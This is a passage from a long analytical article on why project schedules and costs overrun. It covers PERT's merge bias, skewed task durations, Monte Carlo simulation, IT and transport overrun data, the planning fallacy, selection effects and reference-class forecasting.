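| 10 | 1.54 | 0.1% |

Suppose two developers each do ten of Jørgensen's tasks, and the next step needs both sets. Each developer needs 200 hours on average, with a standard deviation of about 22, but the next step starts after about 213 hours on average, or about 223 with four developers. A planner who added the correct means along each path would still forecast too early a start. This merge bias occurs even when durations are symmetric, as normal durations are, so it comes on top of the error from adding modes.

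The Navy team knew about this. The appendix to its 1958 report correctly defined the time of an event as the greatest of the random times of the paths leading to it, but the team's calculation kept only the path with the longest expected duration. Malcolm and his colleagues admitted that, under this simplification, expected times "are always too small" (quoted in Ballesteros-Pérez). Roos and den Hertog later proved the stronger result that, for given mean durations, PERT's figure is the lowest expected project duration that any set of distributions could produce.

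The size of the bias depends on how close the paths' expected times are. At one point in the Navy's example, the two incoming paths had expected times of 58 and 85 weeks, and ignoring the shorter one did no harm. At the final event, the expected times were 92 and 84 weeks, with variances of 38 and 33. If those two paths were independent, the average time until both finished would be only 92.8 weeks, but the chance of meeting the week-82 deadline would fall from 5% to 2%, because both paths would have to finish by then.

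The effect on promised dates can be severe. *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, part of GAO's schedule guidance, gives the example of two test paths that each have a 60% chance of finishing on time. A milestone that needs both has a 36% chance of being on time, and a third such path lowers this to 22%. The guidance also describes the third of the US Coast Guard's National Security Cutters, whose schedule still had 3,920 activities to do in February 2011. The milestone that worried the shipbuilder most, preliminary delivery, was already five days behind and had 57 predecessors. Even if each predecessor had a 99% chance of being on time, independently of the others, the chance that all 57 would be is 56%. The programme had not analysed its schedule risk because the production contract did not require it.

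Klingel described a project in *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* (1966) for which PERT was so biased that it suggested a very good chance of finishing on time when the chance was really very poor. He found the danger greatest when a network has several parallel paths with similar mean durations and large variances. Hartley and Wortham noted in *A Statistical Theory for PERT Critical Path Analysis* (1966) that PERT can also identify the wrong path as critical, which leads managers to watch the wrong activities.

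Later tests on artificial networks gave similar results. In *Project Makespan Estimation*, Naldi and Flamini (2017) tested 20 versions of a network with 135 activities and found that PERT's mean duration was off by 24% on average, compared with 2.4% for a rival approximation. *PERT Completion Times Revisited* simulates simple examples from two textbooks and finds errors serious enough to cast doubt on the usefulness of PERT's duration estimates. In 1981, *Why Projects Are “Always” Late* observed that working project managers generally still treated the length of the critical path as the expected duration of the project.

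### Nine projects with a 90% deadline

Whatever the structure of the project network, PERT's probabilities also assume that activity durations vary independently and that the estimates are right on average. Trietsch and Baker tested both assumptions on past projects for which they had the original estimates and the actual durations.

One set contained nine projects run by the same manager in the same organisation. For each project, Trietsch and Baker calculated the probability, under PERT's assumptions, that the activities would take no longer in total than they actually did. If the assumptions held, the nine probabilities should have been spread evenly between 0% and 100%, but eight were above 90%. A manager who had set each deadline to have a 90% chance of being met under these assumptions would have missed eight of the nine. Trietsch and Baker attribute this mainly to consistently optimistic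 estimates, and partly to PERT's assumption that activity durations are independent.

In a second set of five projects, the same calculation gave 0.09%, 0.7%, 39%, 83% and 99.7%. Three of the five were within one percentage point of 0% or 100%, which should hardly ever happen. Optimism was less of a cause here. The projects varied much more than they would if their activities were independent, so some finished far earlier and others far later than PERT's narrow distribution allowed.

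The independence assumption causes the largest errors in large projects. If 100 independent activities run in sequence, and each has the same mean duration and a standard deviation equal to that mean, the standard deviation of the total is only 10% of its mean. A shared cause of delay, such as a weak team, does not average out in this way. Trietsch and Baker let each project have its own overall pace, estimated from the other projects in its set, and eight of the nine projects then finished by a deadline set to have a 90% chance of being met. The Navy's analysts recognised from the start the need to check estimates against outcomes, but according to Trietsch and Baker, PERT users still were not doing this half a century later.

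### Ranges that are too narrow

The other criticisms concern what an analyst does with the three estimates, but Jørgensen thinks the estimates themselves are a more serious problem. In one of his studies, software professionals gave a minimum and a maximum effort for each part of a project and were supposed to be 90% sure, or almost sure, that the actual effort would fall between them. It did only about 30% of the time. For a normal distribution centred on the right value, a range that holds 30% of outcomes instead of 90% implies that the true standard deviation is more than four times what the estimator believed.

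Jørgensen then examined the effect on PERT, using ranges from five companies in his survey. In the typical company, the minimum was 20% below the most likely figure and the maximum was 20% above it. Putting those numbers into the formula gives (0.8 + 4 + 1.2)/6 = 1, so the PERT mean equals the most likely figure and does not correct the bias.

Jørgensen compared such ranges with the record of 42 small and medium-sized software projects, whose actual effort averaged 142% of the most likely estimate. With ranges like the companies', PERT would have given only 72% of the true mean, and adding the most likely figures would have given 70%. For 440 small tasks at one Norwegian company, where overruns were milder, PERT gave 88% and adding the most likely figures gave 86%. He chose these two sets because he had the data, so the percentages may not be typical of software work.

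If an estimator set the minimum 20% below the most likely figure, the maximum would have had to be about 3.7 times the most likely figure for PERT to give the true mean of the 42 projects. The highest maximum among the five companies was twice the most likely figure. So PERT can correct for skew only if the estimator already expects a lot of it, and a planner who did would probably not have trusted a single best guess.

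Other evidence suggests that PERT users enter nearly symmetric ranges. *Simplified Program Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT)*, from 1999, replaced the three estimates with two and assumed that each activity's duration is normally distributed. This gave results similar to PERT's on 12 real project networks. But the simplified durations could be wrong by more than 10% once an activity's skewness passed 0.28, so the estimates in those networks cannot have been very skewed. Jørgensen's programming task, by comparison, has a skewness of 1.4.

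Part of the problem came from the Navy's instructions. Interviewers were to ask for a pessimistic duration that would hold "barring acts of God". If all the experts expected a research project to succeed, its failure counted as an act of God, so the high estimate did not have to allow for it. As an alternative, the report suggested asking for the duration if the work succeeds and, separately, for the chance that it does. That would suit uncertain research better, because an activity that may never succeed has no sensible maximum. Interviewers could also describe the likely duration as "time you would expect", which could prompt some engineers to give a median or a mean.

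### The case for PERT

PERT's defenders can point out that, besides a finishing date, the Navy's managers needed to know which delays mattered. The slack of each event (how late it can be without delaying the end of the project) helps to show this even when the forecast date is biased. The Navy team also argued, with good reason, that an engineer who estimates a small activity is less likely to repeat an official deadline, because official schedules usually cover only large blocks of work. Dividing the work more finely does not make the total fall further short, because PERT adds means.

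The method also takes little effort and is easy to teach. Ballesteros-Pérez, who is otherwise critical, cites recent work that found the formula for the mean very accurate. He kept the formulas as a fallback for planners who cannot give a mean and standard deviation directly, and designed a version of PERT that lets planners merge parallel paths by hand. By Sullivan and Hayya's account of realistic cases, PERT's errors for a single activity are smaller than most planners' uncertainty about the work.

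The dispute continues. In January 2026 Paul Giammalvo, who teaches project management, urged readers of the *PM World Journal* to stop using PERT because nobody had results showing that it works. In February Smith (2026), who had used PERT throughout his career, replied in *In Defense of PERT-PLUS* that the fault lies with the users. He argued that the formula gives an average, so a project scheduled on it has only about an even chance of finishing in time. He proposed adding two standard deviations to the estimate for each activity, to raise the activity's chance of being on time to about 95%, but conceded that this was not yet proven in practice.

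Smith is right that many managers treat an average as a promise, but his remedy of adding two standard deviations to each activity's mean adds too much time to a chain of activities. In his example, an activity with estimates of 7, 10 and 20 days has a PERT mean of 11.2 days and a padded duration of 15.5. Ten such activities in a row come to 155 days, but if they are independent, the whole chain needs only about 125 days for the same two-standard-deviation margin. The margin also depends on the estimated range, so a planner whose ranges are too narrow gets too little protection.

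In April, Smith gave a longer assessment. He found several flaws in the formula himself, including the equal weight that the normal curve gives to early and late finishes, and then studied triangular distributions and simulation. He also argued that no estimating technique could be the main cause of a project's success or delay, because so much of a project is beyond its managers' control. That is a fair answer to Giammalvo's demand for success stories. But PERT also produces probability estimates, and anyone with records can check those, as Trietsch and Baker did.

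### Monte Carlo simulation

The usual replacement for PERT is Monte Carlo simulation, which Van Slyke proposed for project networks in 1963. Each run draws a random set of durations and finds the longest path through the network. The finishing times from thousands of runs approximate the distribution of the project's duration, so no normal approximation is needed. The simulation also avoids merge bias, because each run uses whichever path is longest for that set of durations.

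A simulation also gives each activity a criticality index, which Sullivan and Hayya define as the share of runs in which the activity lies on the longest path. The index is more useful than a single critical path. If two parallel activities are equally likely to be the slower one, each has an index of about 50%, so a manager knows to watch both. PERT would pick only one of them.

Computing time held the method back for years. Van Slyke estimated that a good figure for the mean needed 10,000 runs, which Naldi and Flamini report took 20 minutes on an IBM 7090 for a project with 200 activities and triangular distributions. Researchers found ways to reduce the number of runs. One was to pair each run with another that used the mirror image of its random draws, so that long durations in one were matched by short durations in the other. In an example that Sullivan and Hayya cite, this cut the variance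 of the estimated mean to a fifth. Such savings hardly matter now, since by Naldi and Flamini's figures a good laptop is about two million times faster than the IBM 7090, and the 52 real projects they examined had 81 work packages on average.

US government guidance favours simulation. GAO calls merge bias one of the most important reasons to analyse schedule risk. It asks for a statistical distribution of a programme's total duration that combines every path according to its risks and the logic of the schedule, and describes Monte Carlo simulation as an accepted way to get one. GAO says a simulation of the Coast Guard cutter's schedule could have shown the combined effect of the parallel paths and how much margin the schedule needed. Officials said they would carry out a schedule risk analysis for the next ship.

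Trietsch and Baker describe commercial tools that go further, combining simulation with a risk register, which lists events that might disrupt the work and the likelihood and effect of each. Users can also enter correlations between activities instead of assuming independence. But the same people who supplied the three estimates usually supply all of these inputs, and Trietsch and Baker doubt the results unless the inputs are based on sound analysis, such as statistics on past performance. They add that most projects don't use such tools, perhaps because the tools require so much input.

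Simulation does not correct narrow ranges. If each task in a model can take from 20% less to 20% more than its most likely duration, the average total will equal the sum of the most likely durations, however many times the simulation runs. Jørgensen makes this point about both PERT and simulation. He proposes that estimators choose from a few ready-made skewed distributions that reflect the accuracy of past estimates, instead of naming a minimum and a maximum.

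Narrow ranges also make simulation underestimate the delay where paths meet, which is where it should do best. This delay, called merge bias, is proportional to the standard deviation. If two independent paths each take 100 days on average and the planners' ranges imply a standard deviation of 5 days, the simulation will add about 3 days for the merge. But if the planners' 90% ranges hold only 30% of outcomes, the standard deviation is about 21 days and the average delay is 12 days.

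## Are real project stages skewed, and does that explain overruns?

Records of finished work show the skew that the arithmetic assumes. Most tasks and projects end near their estimates, but a few take several times as long or cost several times as much, so an honest estimate of the most likely outcome will be too low on average. Projects also overrun because people are optimistic, promoters quote low figures, governments and customers choose the proposals that look cheapest, and plans grow. Some of these causes produce almost the same pattern in the data as skew does.

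Researchers have measured overruns in calendar time, hours of effort and money. Forecasting dates requires data on calendar time, but most of the data concern money, and a project's overruns in time and money can differ widely. Buehler, Griffin and Ross recount in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994) that planners in 1957 expected the Sydney Opera House to open early in 1963 at a cost of $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. The project took almost three times as long as planned and cost more than fourteen times as much.

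### Tasks and activities

In Jørgensen's 42 software projects, actual effort averaged 1.42 times the estimate, with a median ratio of about 1.1 and a mode of about 1.0. He had asked for estimates of the most likely effort, so honest answers would produce a mode of 1.0. In his 440 small tasks, effort averaged 1.16 times the estimate, and the median and mode were both about 1.0. The modes are approximate because he read them off histograms, but fitted gamma distributions gave about the same values.

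For calendar time, Trietsch and Baker tested records from many projects to see whether the ratio of each activity's actual duration to its estimate follows a lognormal distribution. The distribution was plausible in every case, though sometimes only after a correction for early finishes reported as on time. In the residential construction project where many reported durations exactly matched their estimates, the raw ratios failed the test. After Trietsch and Baker removed the exact matches and allowed for rounding, the remaining ratios passed easily. The correction removes the points that spoil the fit, so this is weaker support than a pass without it would be.

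The corrected fit for that project has a sigma of 0.36, and the project's median activity took about three quarters of its estimated time. So durations can be right-skewed even when most estimates were generous, and skew alone doesn't make a project late.

Other projects were much less predictable. In these records, the standard deviation is typically about equal to the mean. A lognormal distribution with that spread has a sigma of 0.83 and a mean 2.8 times its mode. A planner who correctly estimated the most likely duration of each activity would therefore allow, on average, little more than a third of the time needed.

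Construction delays are also right-skewed. Vazquez (2023), in *Emerge of scaling in project schedules*, models each activity as either slipping or not, with the length of any slip following a lognormal distribution. The best fit to recorded delays has a sigma of 1.20, so when an activity slips, the average slip is about twice the median.

He also examined the planned durations in 118 construction schedules, each with at least 1,000 activities. Most activities were short, but the number of long ones fell off slowly, following a power law above ten days. A few long activities therefore account for much of the planned time, and their variation does not average out as it would across a thousand activities of equal length. When Vazquez replaced the planned durations with random ones that had the same average but a thinner tail, the forecast delays were shorter.

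The delays he forecasts are harder to believe than the shapes of the distributions. For most of the 118 projects, the model gives a 95% chance of finishing more than about ten years late.

### What whole projects cost

The largest data set on overruns concerns information technology (IT). Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford and the IT University of Copenhagen, has argued for two decades that overruns are systematic. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 projects that ended between 2002 and 2014. About half came from companies and half from US government agencies, through freedom-of-information requests. The data include both estimated and actual costs for 4,677 of the projects.

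The average project cost 1.8 times its estimate, but the median ratio was 1.0 and the most likely ratio was close to that. Overruns and underruns were about equally common. The same pattern held for each type of project.

| Type of IT project | Number | Median cost ratio | Mean cost ratio | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise resource planning (company-wide business software) | 1,612 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 80 |
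| Human resource management | 459 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 38 |
| Management information systems | 216 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 80 |
| Supply chain management | 684 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 280 |
| Other | 1,706 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 240 |

The difference between 1.0 and 1.8 comes from the tail. The worst case was a small job to customise a workflow that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000. That one project accounts for 7% or 8% of the average overrun across all 4,677 projects.

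Among projects that cost at least twice their estimate, the ratio of cost to estimate follows a power law. The chance that one of these projects exceeds *x* times its estimate is (*x*/2)^−1.3. By this formula, 41% of them reach four times the estimate and 12% reach ten times. Flyvbjerg and colleagues give the exponent as 2.3 because they describe the probability density. Their exponent corresponds to an α of 1.3 in the Pareto formula for stage durations, so the mean is finite but the variance is infinite. A lognormal distribution fitted the data significantly worse.

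If the fit starts anywhere between 7.1 and 18.8 times the estimate, α falls below 1 and even the mean is infinite. Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude from this that the average IT overrun does not exist. Their main fit, which covers the most projects, implies a finite mean, although the average would vary greatly from sample to sample.

They propose that such tails arise because the parts of an IT system depend on one another, so a problem in one part spreads. To test this, they simulated a project with 300 components, about half of them unconnected. One component was linked to 75 others and another to 25. In each run, one random component overran by up to 280 times its cost, and the overrun spread in full to every component it could reach. Over 5,000 runs, the totals had a power-law tail with an exponent of 2.5, close to the 2.3 in the real data. But the simulated tail began at 29 times the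 estimate, compared with 2 times in the real data, and they assumed the sizes of the initial overruns. The simulation therefore shows that cascades can produce a heavy tail, but doesn't establish that they caused the one in the real data.

The real tail may be even thicker than the one in this sample, which leaves out cancelled projects. Only 29 of the 367 companies that Flyvbjerg and colleagues approached shared their records, and companies that track their performance well enough to share it probably perform better than others.

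Cost increases in transport projects are similarly skewed, but only early in the projects' lives. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, followed 292 Swedish road and rail investments from their first appearance in a national plan until they were ready to build. Over that period, their estimated costs rose by almost 60% on average, after adjustment for construction prices. But the most likely change was close to zero, half the projects had increases of 20% or less, and three quarters had increases of less than 50%, which is below the average.

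The tail is thicker than that of a lognormal distribution with the same median and 75th percentile, which would have an average rise of only about 27%.

For 276 projects finished between 2004 and 2022, the final cost was on average 4% above the estimate at the government's final approval, with a median overrun of 1%. But the standard deviation was 22%, so individual projects missed by a lot in both directions.

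The choice of starting estimate partly explains why published averages for cost overruns differ. Eliasson cites an average overrun of 8% for Norwegian roads and one of 135% for roads paid for by US development aid. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013) attributes most of the difference between studies to whether they use nominal or inflation-adjusted prices. A rise in the price of steel makes a bridge cost more without making it late, so this problem doesn't affect records of how long projects take.

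### How late whole projects and technologies are

Flyvbjerg and colleagues had planned and actual schedules for only 962 of their IT projects. Schedule overruns above about 8% also fitted a power law, but with a much thinner tail than cost overruns. The fitted curve implies that, of the projects that took at least twice as long as planned, 20% took at least four times as long as planned and 2.5% took at least ten times as long, compared with 41% and 12% for costs. The fitted schedule ratio has a finite mean and variance, so adding mean durations still makes sense for projects like these. The tests could not rule out a power law for schedules, but they did not show that the tail follows one.

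An earlier study by Little, which Flyvbjerg and colleagues summarise, covered 106 software projects at one company. On average, the projects took twice as long as estimated, and the worst overran by almost 700%. Little concluded that the ratio of actual to estimated time followed a lognormal distribution.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues note that projects over budget are typically late too, but the average cost and schedule overruns can differ a lot. In one set of 72 system development projects in their review, costs overran by 67% on average and schedules by 22%. In another set of 89, costs overran by 10% and schedules by 23%. A team can sometimes finish sooner by spending more on extra people, and a project waiting for a supplier may lose months while spending little.

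NASA rates a technology's maturity on a scale of technology readiness levels, from 1 for basic principles to 9 for a system proven in flight. The time a technology takes to move from one level to the next is close to what a forecaster means by a stage. Kenley and El-Khoury (2012) compared these transition times for NASA and the US Department of Energy and found the two sets statistically similar. They plotted the times on a logarithmic scale, which suits durations that differ by multiples.

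In *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007) modelled the link between technology readiness and schedule slippage using data on NASA programmes. They started from the US Government Accountability Office's finding that immature technology is a main cause of delay in military space systems. Conrow later used the same 28 programmes to re-examine their claims, including those about the probability distribution of schedule changes, in *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change*.

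Twenty-eight programmes are too few to show how often a delay of five or ten times the plan occurs. The data on transition times also omit technologies that stalled, because only a technology that reached the next level has a transition time. The IT data similarly omit cancelled projects, so the records probably understate the tail of long delays that a forecaster should worry about most.

### What each explanation predicts

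Each explanation of overruns implies a different pattern in the records.

| Explanation | Expected pattern of overruns | What else should be true |
|---|---|---|
| Honest most likely estimates of skewed work | Peak near zero, long tail of large overruns | Estimates of the mean would be right on average |
| Most likely figures added over many independent stages | Almost every project over its estimate | The share of projects that overrun rises with the number of stages |
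| Optimism | Whole distribution shifted towards overruns | Even worst-case estimates are too low |
| Deliberate understatement | Whole distribution shifted where approval is at stake | Little bias where nobody needs approval |
| Selection of low estimates | Chosen projects overrun on average | Tougher competition brings larger overruns |
| Changes of scope | Growth while the design is still changing | Little overrun against an estimate of the final design |

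In most data sets, several of these causes are present at once. The IT results are evidence against any cause that raises the cost of every project, because about half the projects cost no more than their estimates. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also say that the estimates were typically "most likely" figures with a contingency of at most 15%. Honest "most likely" estimates of very skewed costs would produce the observed ratios of actual to estimated cost, which peak near 1.0 and average 1.8.

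The overruns seen in IT projects do not match the pattern that adding the most likely values of independent stages would produce. In the ten-task example, the total exceeded the sum of the most likely durations more than 99% of the time. If planners had built IT budgets that way from many independent parts, nearly every project would have gone over budget.

The data fit better if the stages of a project tend to overrun together. When lognormal stages with the same sigma are perfectly correlated, the total is as skewed as a single stage, and the sum of the modes is the mode of the total. The most likely duration then equals the estimate, while a few projects take far longer. Trietsch and Baker's finding that each project has its own overall pace also supports this explanation.

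Jørgensen says that faulty addition inside the 42 projects could have caused their skewed ratios, but he calls it highly speculative to treat the skew as evidence of that. His caution is justified, because faulty addition of many independent tasks would have moved the peak of the ratios above 1.0, and the peak was at about 1.0.

### Optimism and the planning fallacy

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for people's belief that their own project will go as planned, even though they know that most similar projects ran late. They suggested that planners think through how a task will unfold and neglect how long comparable tasks have taken. Adding the stage estimates correctly would not fix this error, because each estimate would already be too low.

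Buehler and colleagues tested this on 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses. Each student predicted a submission date as accurately as possible, then gave one date assuming everything went as well as it could and another assuming everything went as badly as it could.

| Prediction | Average predicted days | Share of students who finished in that time |
|---|---|---|
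| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes as badly as possible | 48.6 | 48.7% |

The students actually took 55.5 days on average. That figure leaves out four who still had not finished two semesters later, so the true average was longer.

Taken alone, the students' best estimates could be honest estimates of the most likely duration. If about 30% of people finish before the mode of a lognormal distribution, its sigma is 0.53 and its mean is about 1.5 times the mode, close to the students' average of 1.6 times their prediction. But skew alone can't explain the worst-case dates, which held less than half the time. An honest worst case should hold nearly every time, however skewed the distribution.

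Their later studies also suggest that the problem lies partly in how people view their own work. Students who thought aloud while predicting talked mostly about how the task would go, not about earlier tasks. Students told to connect past experience with the current prediction lost their optimistic bias. Observers overestimated how long another person would take. The skew of the task was the same whoever made the prediction, so it cannot account for the difference.

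The students' best estimates had a correlation of 0.77 with their actual times, which suggests that a forecaster could correct such estimates instead of discarding them. *Backward planning*, a later study of whether planning from the goal backwards helps, cites similar underestimates for a wide range of personal, academic and work-related tasks.

It is less clear how much optimism adds to overruns on large projects. Buehler and colleagues studied individuals, who had no budget office, contractor or contingency. Eliasson accepts that optimism could be the main cause of infrastructure overruns, but sees little conclusive evidence that it is. If IT managers were uniformly optimistic, the median ratio would also have been above 1.0, unless contingencies cancelled the effect.

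### Understating the cost to win approval

People who want a project built have a motive to quote a low figure, because a proposal that looks cheap beats its rivals and governments rarely abandon a project once it is under way. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl raised the possibility of deliberate underestimation in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects: Error or Lie?* (2002). Flyvbjerg later argued that if forecasters were only making mistakes, their errors would be spread more evenly around zero. His group had also found that cost escalation had not declined over 70 years, though forecasters who were merely mistaken would have had plenty of time to learn.

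If people usually underestimated on purpose to win approval, underestimates should disappear where nobody needs approval. The thesis students had no budget to win and were still too optimistic, so people can underestimate without a motive to deceive, though railway promoters may still do it deliberately.

The IT data offer a partial test. Government projects, which often need formal approval, cost 2.1 times their estimates on average, compared with 1.4 times for private ones. But the medians were 1.0 and 0.9 respectively, so the difference lies mostly in the tail. Routine understatement would have raised the median as well. A minority of projects could still have had badly understated estimates.

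In Sweden, the Transport Administration prepares the estimates. Eliasson, who works part-time for the agency, argues that it gains nothing by understating them because its budget depends on total national grants. He also notes that local and industrial backers benefit from a low early estimate, and that the government sometimes orders the agency to include a project before anyone has assessed its costs in detail.

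### Choosing the projects that look cheapest

Overruns can arise even if estimates are unbiased. Suppose ten road schemes would each cost $100 million, and an estimator puts five at $80 million and five at $120 million, so the average estimate is correct. A government that can afford five schemes picks those with the low estimates, and each one overruns by 25%. It doesn't build the overestimated schemes, so nobody sees those errors. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the prize.

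Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, proved a general version. Let *X* be a project's true payoff and *Y* its forecast payoff, and suppose forecasts are correct on average over all candidates, so that E[*Y* − *X*] = 0. If a high *Y* makes a project at all more likely to be approved, even when other considerations also matter, then the average of *Y* − *X* among approved projects is greater than zero, and it grows as the threshold for approval rises.

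They then measured how large the effect could be, using 461 road and rail investments that were candidates for a Swedish national plan. They treated the listed costs and benefits as true, added random errors to both, and picked the 100 projects with the highest estimated ratio of benefits to costs. The chosen projects overran their cost estimates by about 15% on average when the errors were about 30%, and by about 30% when the errors were about 50%.

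In another test, Eliasson and Fosgerau enlarged the pool tenfold and chose one project in ten, with errors of about 40%. Costs came in almost 40% above the estimates. Average overruns in 21 earlier studies ranged from zero to 50%, so selection alone could account for overruns of the usual size. They say this refutes Flyvbjerg's argument for deception but not his conclusion.

A peak near zero overrun and a long tail do not prove that planners honestly reported their most likely costs, because selection can also produce that pattern. The simulated cost errors were lognormal, so they were skewed before selection. In the run with 30% errors, the most likely cost ratio before selection was 0.87, the median 0.96 and the mean 1.00. A rough calculation, which treats the chosen projects' errors as still lognormal, gives 1.02, 1.10 and 1.15 after selection.

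Researchers need other evidence to separate the two, such as a record of what the estimators meant or the degree of competition. Jørgensen had such a record for his 42 projects because he had asked for the most likely effort. He also notes that effort overruns are common in competitive settings like that of the 42 projects and not in less competitive ones like that of the 440 tasks. That fits selection, since a customer who compares bids tends to pick a low one.

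The Swedish figures also fit. Planners rarely drop a project after it enters the national plan, so the early estimate largely determines what gets built, and costs then rise above that estimate. Late estimates eliminate few projects and are nearly unbiased.

The same effect can make promised dates too early. A customer who chooses the supplier with the earliest promised delivery will tend to pick one who underestimated the time. Choosing by price affects the date only to the extent that low prices and short schedules are correlated.

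### Changes of scope, and the dispute between Love and Flyvbjerg

Some overruns occur because the finished project differs from the one originally estimated. A road gains a junction or a tunnel, or engineers discover poor soil after surveying the route. On this view, comparing the final cost with an early figure compares two different projects. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) describes two camps. "Evolution theorists" blame changes of scope, while "psycho strategists", led by Flyvbjerg, blame optimism and deception. The paper places Peter Love, a professor at Curtin University in Australia, closer to the first camp because he stresses the project's content more than people's behaviour.

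The Swedish data support the idea that costs grow while the design is still changing. Costs rise by almost 60% before a project is ready to build and by only a few percent afterwards. If scope changes were neutral, they would shrink projects about as often as they enlarged them, but Eliasson found that costs rose for about 70% of projects during planning. He thinks incentives push costs up because, once a project is safe from cancellation, its managers have little reason to look for savings, and landowners and municipalities whose consent it needs can demand additions. So scope change is partly a result of the early commitment to build.

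The share of overruns caused by project changes is difficult to measure, because Swedish project files rarely record how much each change added to the cost. A forecast for the original road could reasonably leave out an extra junction, which is new work, but the duration of the original stage should include dealing with poor soil, which was there all along. A 1999 Dutch study by Nijkamp and Ubbels found overruns of up to 20%. *Cost overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (2013) reports that the study attributed them to price rises, incomplete estimates and adjustments to the projects, with no major role for strategic behaviour.

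The disagreement became openly hostile when Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, likened the conclusions of Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl to fake news. They argued that "error or lie" is a false choice that does not match how governments procure large works. Flyvbjerg and 13 co-authors replied that the critique contained 14 serious statistical errors. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era*, answered that the evidence for the planning fallacy rests on methodological artefacts.

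Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues replied again in *On de-bunking "Fake News" in the post-truth era* (2019), complaining that their critics had not answered the list of errors. They also attacked Ika's study of 161 projects, which the critics had cited. That study used supervisors' recollections on a seven-point scale and counted 1 to 3 as failure and 4 to 7 as success, so random answers would make 57% of projects successful. The objection is fair, but it does little to explain what causes overruns.

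The accepted manuscript by Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui said that an estimate should come with its relative standard deviation. Flyvbjerg objected that cost overruns are asymmetrical and fat-tailed, so a standard deviation misleads by suggesting that overruns and underruns are equally likely. The published version dropped the phrase about standard deviation.

Flyvbjerg was right that costs are right-skewed, but the skew weakens his own case for deception. If costs are strongly right-skewed, forecasters who honestly report the most likely cost will still underestimate on average. His later IT data, with a peak near 1.0 and a mean of 1.8, look much like that.

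## Can past projects correct the forecast?

A planner can correct for overruns without knowing their cause. If similar projects usually took 30% longer than planned, the planner can add 30% to the new plan, whether skew, optimism or deceit made the old plans too short. This is called reference-class forecasting, and the similar past projects are the reference class. The method tends to improve forecasts for roads, railways and buildings when good records exist. It helps much less with a technology that nobody has built, because the forecast depends mostly on which past cases the forecaster picks.

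### From book sales to railways

The method comes from Kahneman and Tversky (1977), the psychologists who named the planning fallacy. *Intuitive Prediction*, their report for the US Defense Department, published in 1979, distinguishes what an expert knows about the case at hand from what they know about how similar cases turned out. Planners rely mostly on the first, so they overlook how easily something can go wrong. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each problem is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large. Adding a margin rarely helps enough, because people keep the adjusted figure too close to their first one. Kahneman and Tversky suggested asking instead how long similar projects usually take.

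Their procedure has five steps, which they illustrated with a publisher forecasting the sales of a book.

1. Choose a reference class, such as books on the same topic.
2. Find or estimate the distribution of outcomes in that class. Here the average book sells 4,000 copies.
3. Make an intuitive estimate for this book, say 12,000 copies.
4. Judge how well such estimates predict sales, as a correlation ρ (rho) between 0 and 1. A publisher who can tell which of two manuscripts will sell better 80% of the time has a ρ of roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.6.
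5. Move the estimate towards the class average. The forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies.

If the publisher's impressions had no predictive value, ρ would be zero and the forecast would be 4,000 for every book. Under standard assumptions, the range for one book is √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the range for its class, so even a publisher with a ρ of 0.6 should give a range 80% as wide. Kahneman and Tversky warned that nobody had systematically evaluated these procedures.

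Kahneman and Dan Lovallo brought the method to managers in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2003, but made a mistake in the arithmetic. In a passage that Collins quotes in *The outside view*, a studio expects a film to earn $95 million, similar films average $40 million, and ρ is again 0.6. They give a corrected forecast of $62 million, but the 1977 formula gives $73 million. They gave the 0.6 weight to the class average instead of the studio's estimate. With their version, the corrected forecast for a studio with no predictive ability would stay at $95 million.

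Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells the story that Kahneman used to explain the idea. Kahneman's team was writing a school curriculum in Israel and estimated that it would need between 18 and 30 months. When asked how long comparable teams had taken, the team's curriculum expert realised that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken between seven and ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished after eight years. The point by which a team had an even chance of finishing was later still, because the teams that gave up also count. If the successful teams' finishing times were spread evenly between seven and ten years, half of all teams had finished by about nine and a half years.

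Flyvbjerg reduced the procedure to three steps: choose the class, establish its distribution, and place the new project in it. Kahneman and Tversky's formula gives the planner's estimate less weight when it predicts poorly. In Flyvbjerg's version, the class instead consists of overruns, the percentages by which past projects exceeded their estimates, and the planner raises the new estimate by the typical overrun. The forecast still scales with the estimate, so the method works only if estimates are wrong in a fairly consistent way.

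### Why totals avoid the addition problem

Suppose Jørgensen's developer had finished many ten-task projects and had planned each one at 150 hours by adding the most likely durations. The projects would have taken 200 hours on average, with half taking more than 198 and a tenth more than 230. The developer could then add 33% to a new plan to match the average, 32% for a 50% chance of finishing in time, or 53% for a 90% chance, without knowing anything about the distribution of a single task's duration.

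The records also reflect things that a model of the stages can miss, such as tasks that run late together, paths that must merge, finished work that waits for its planned date, and stages that nobody listed. If funders tend to choose the projects that look cheapest, the overruns of the chosen projects also reflect that selection.

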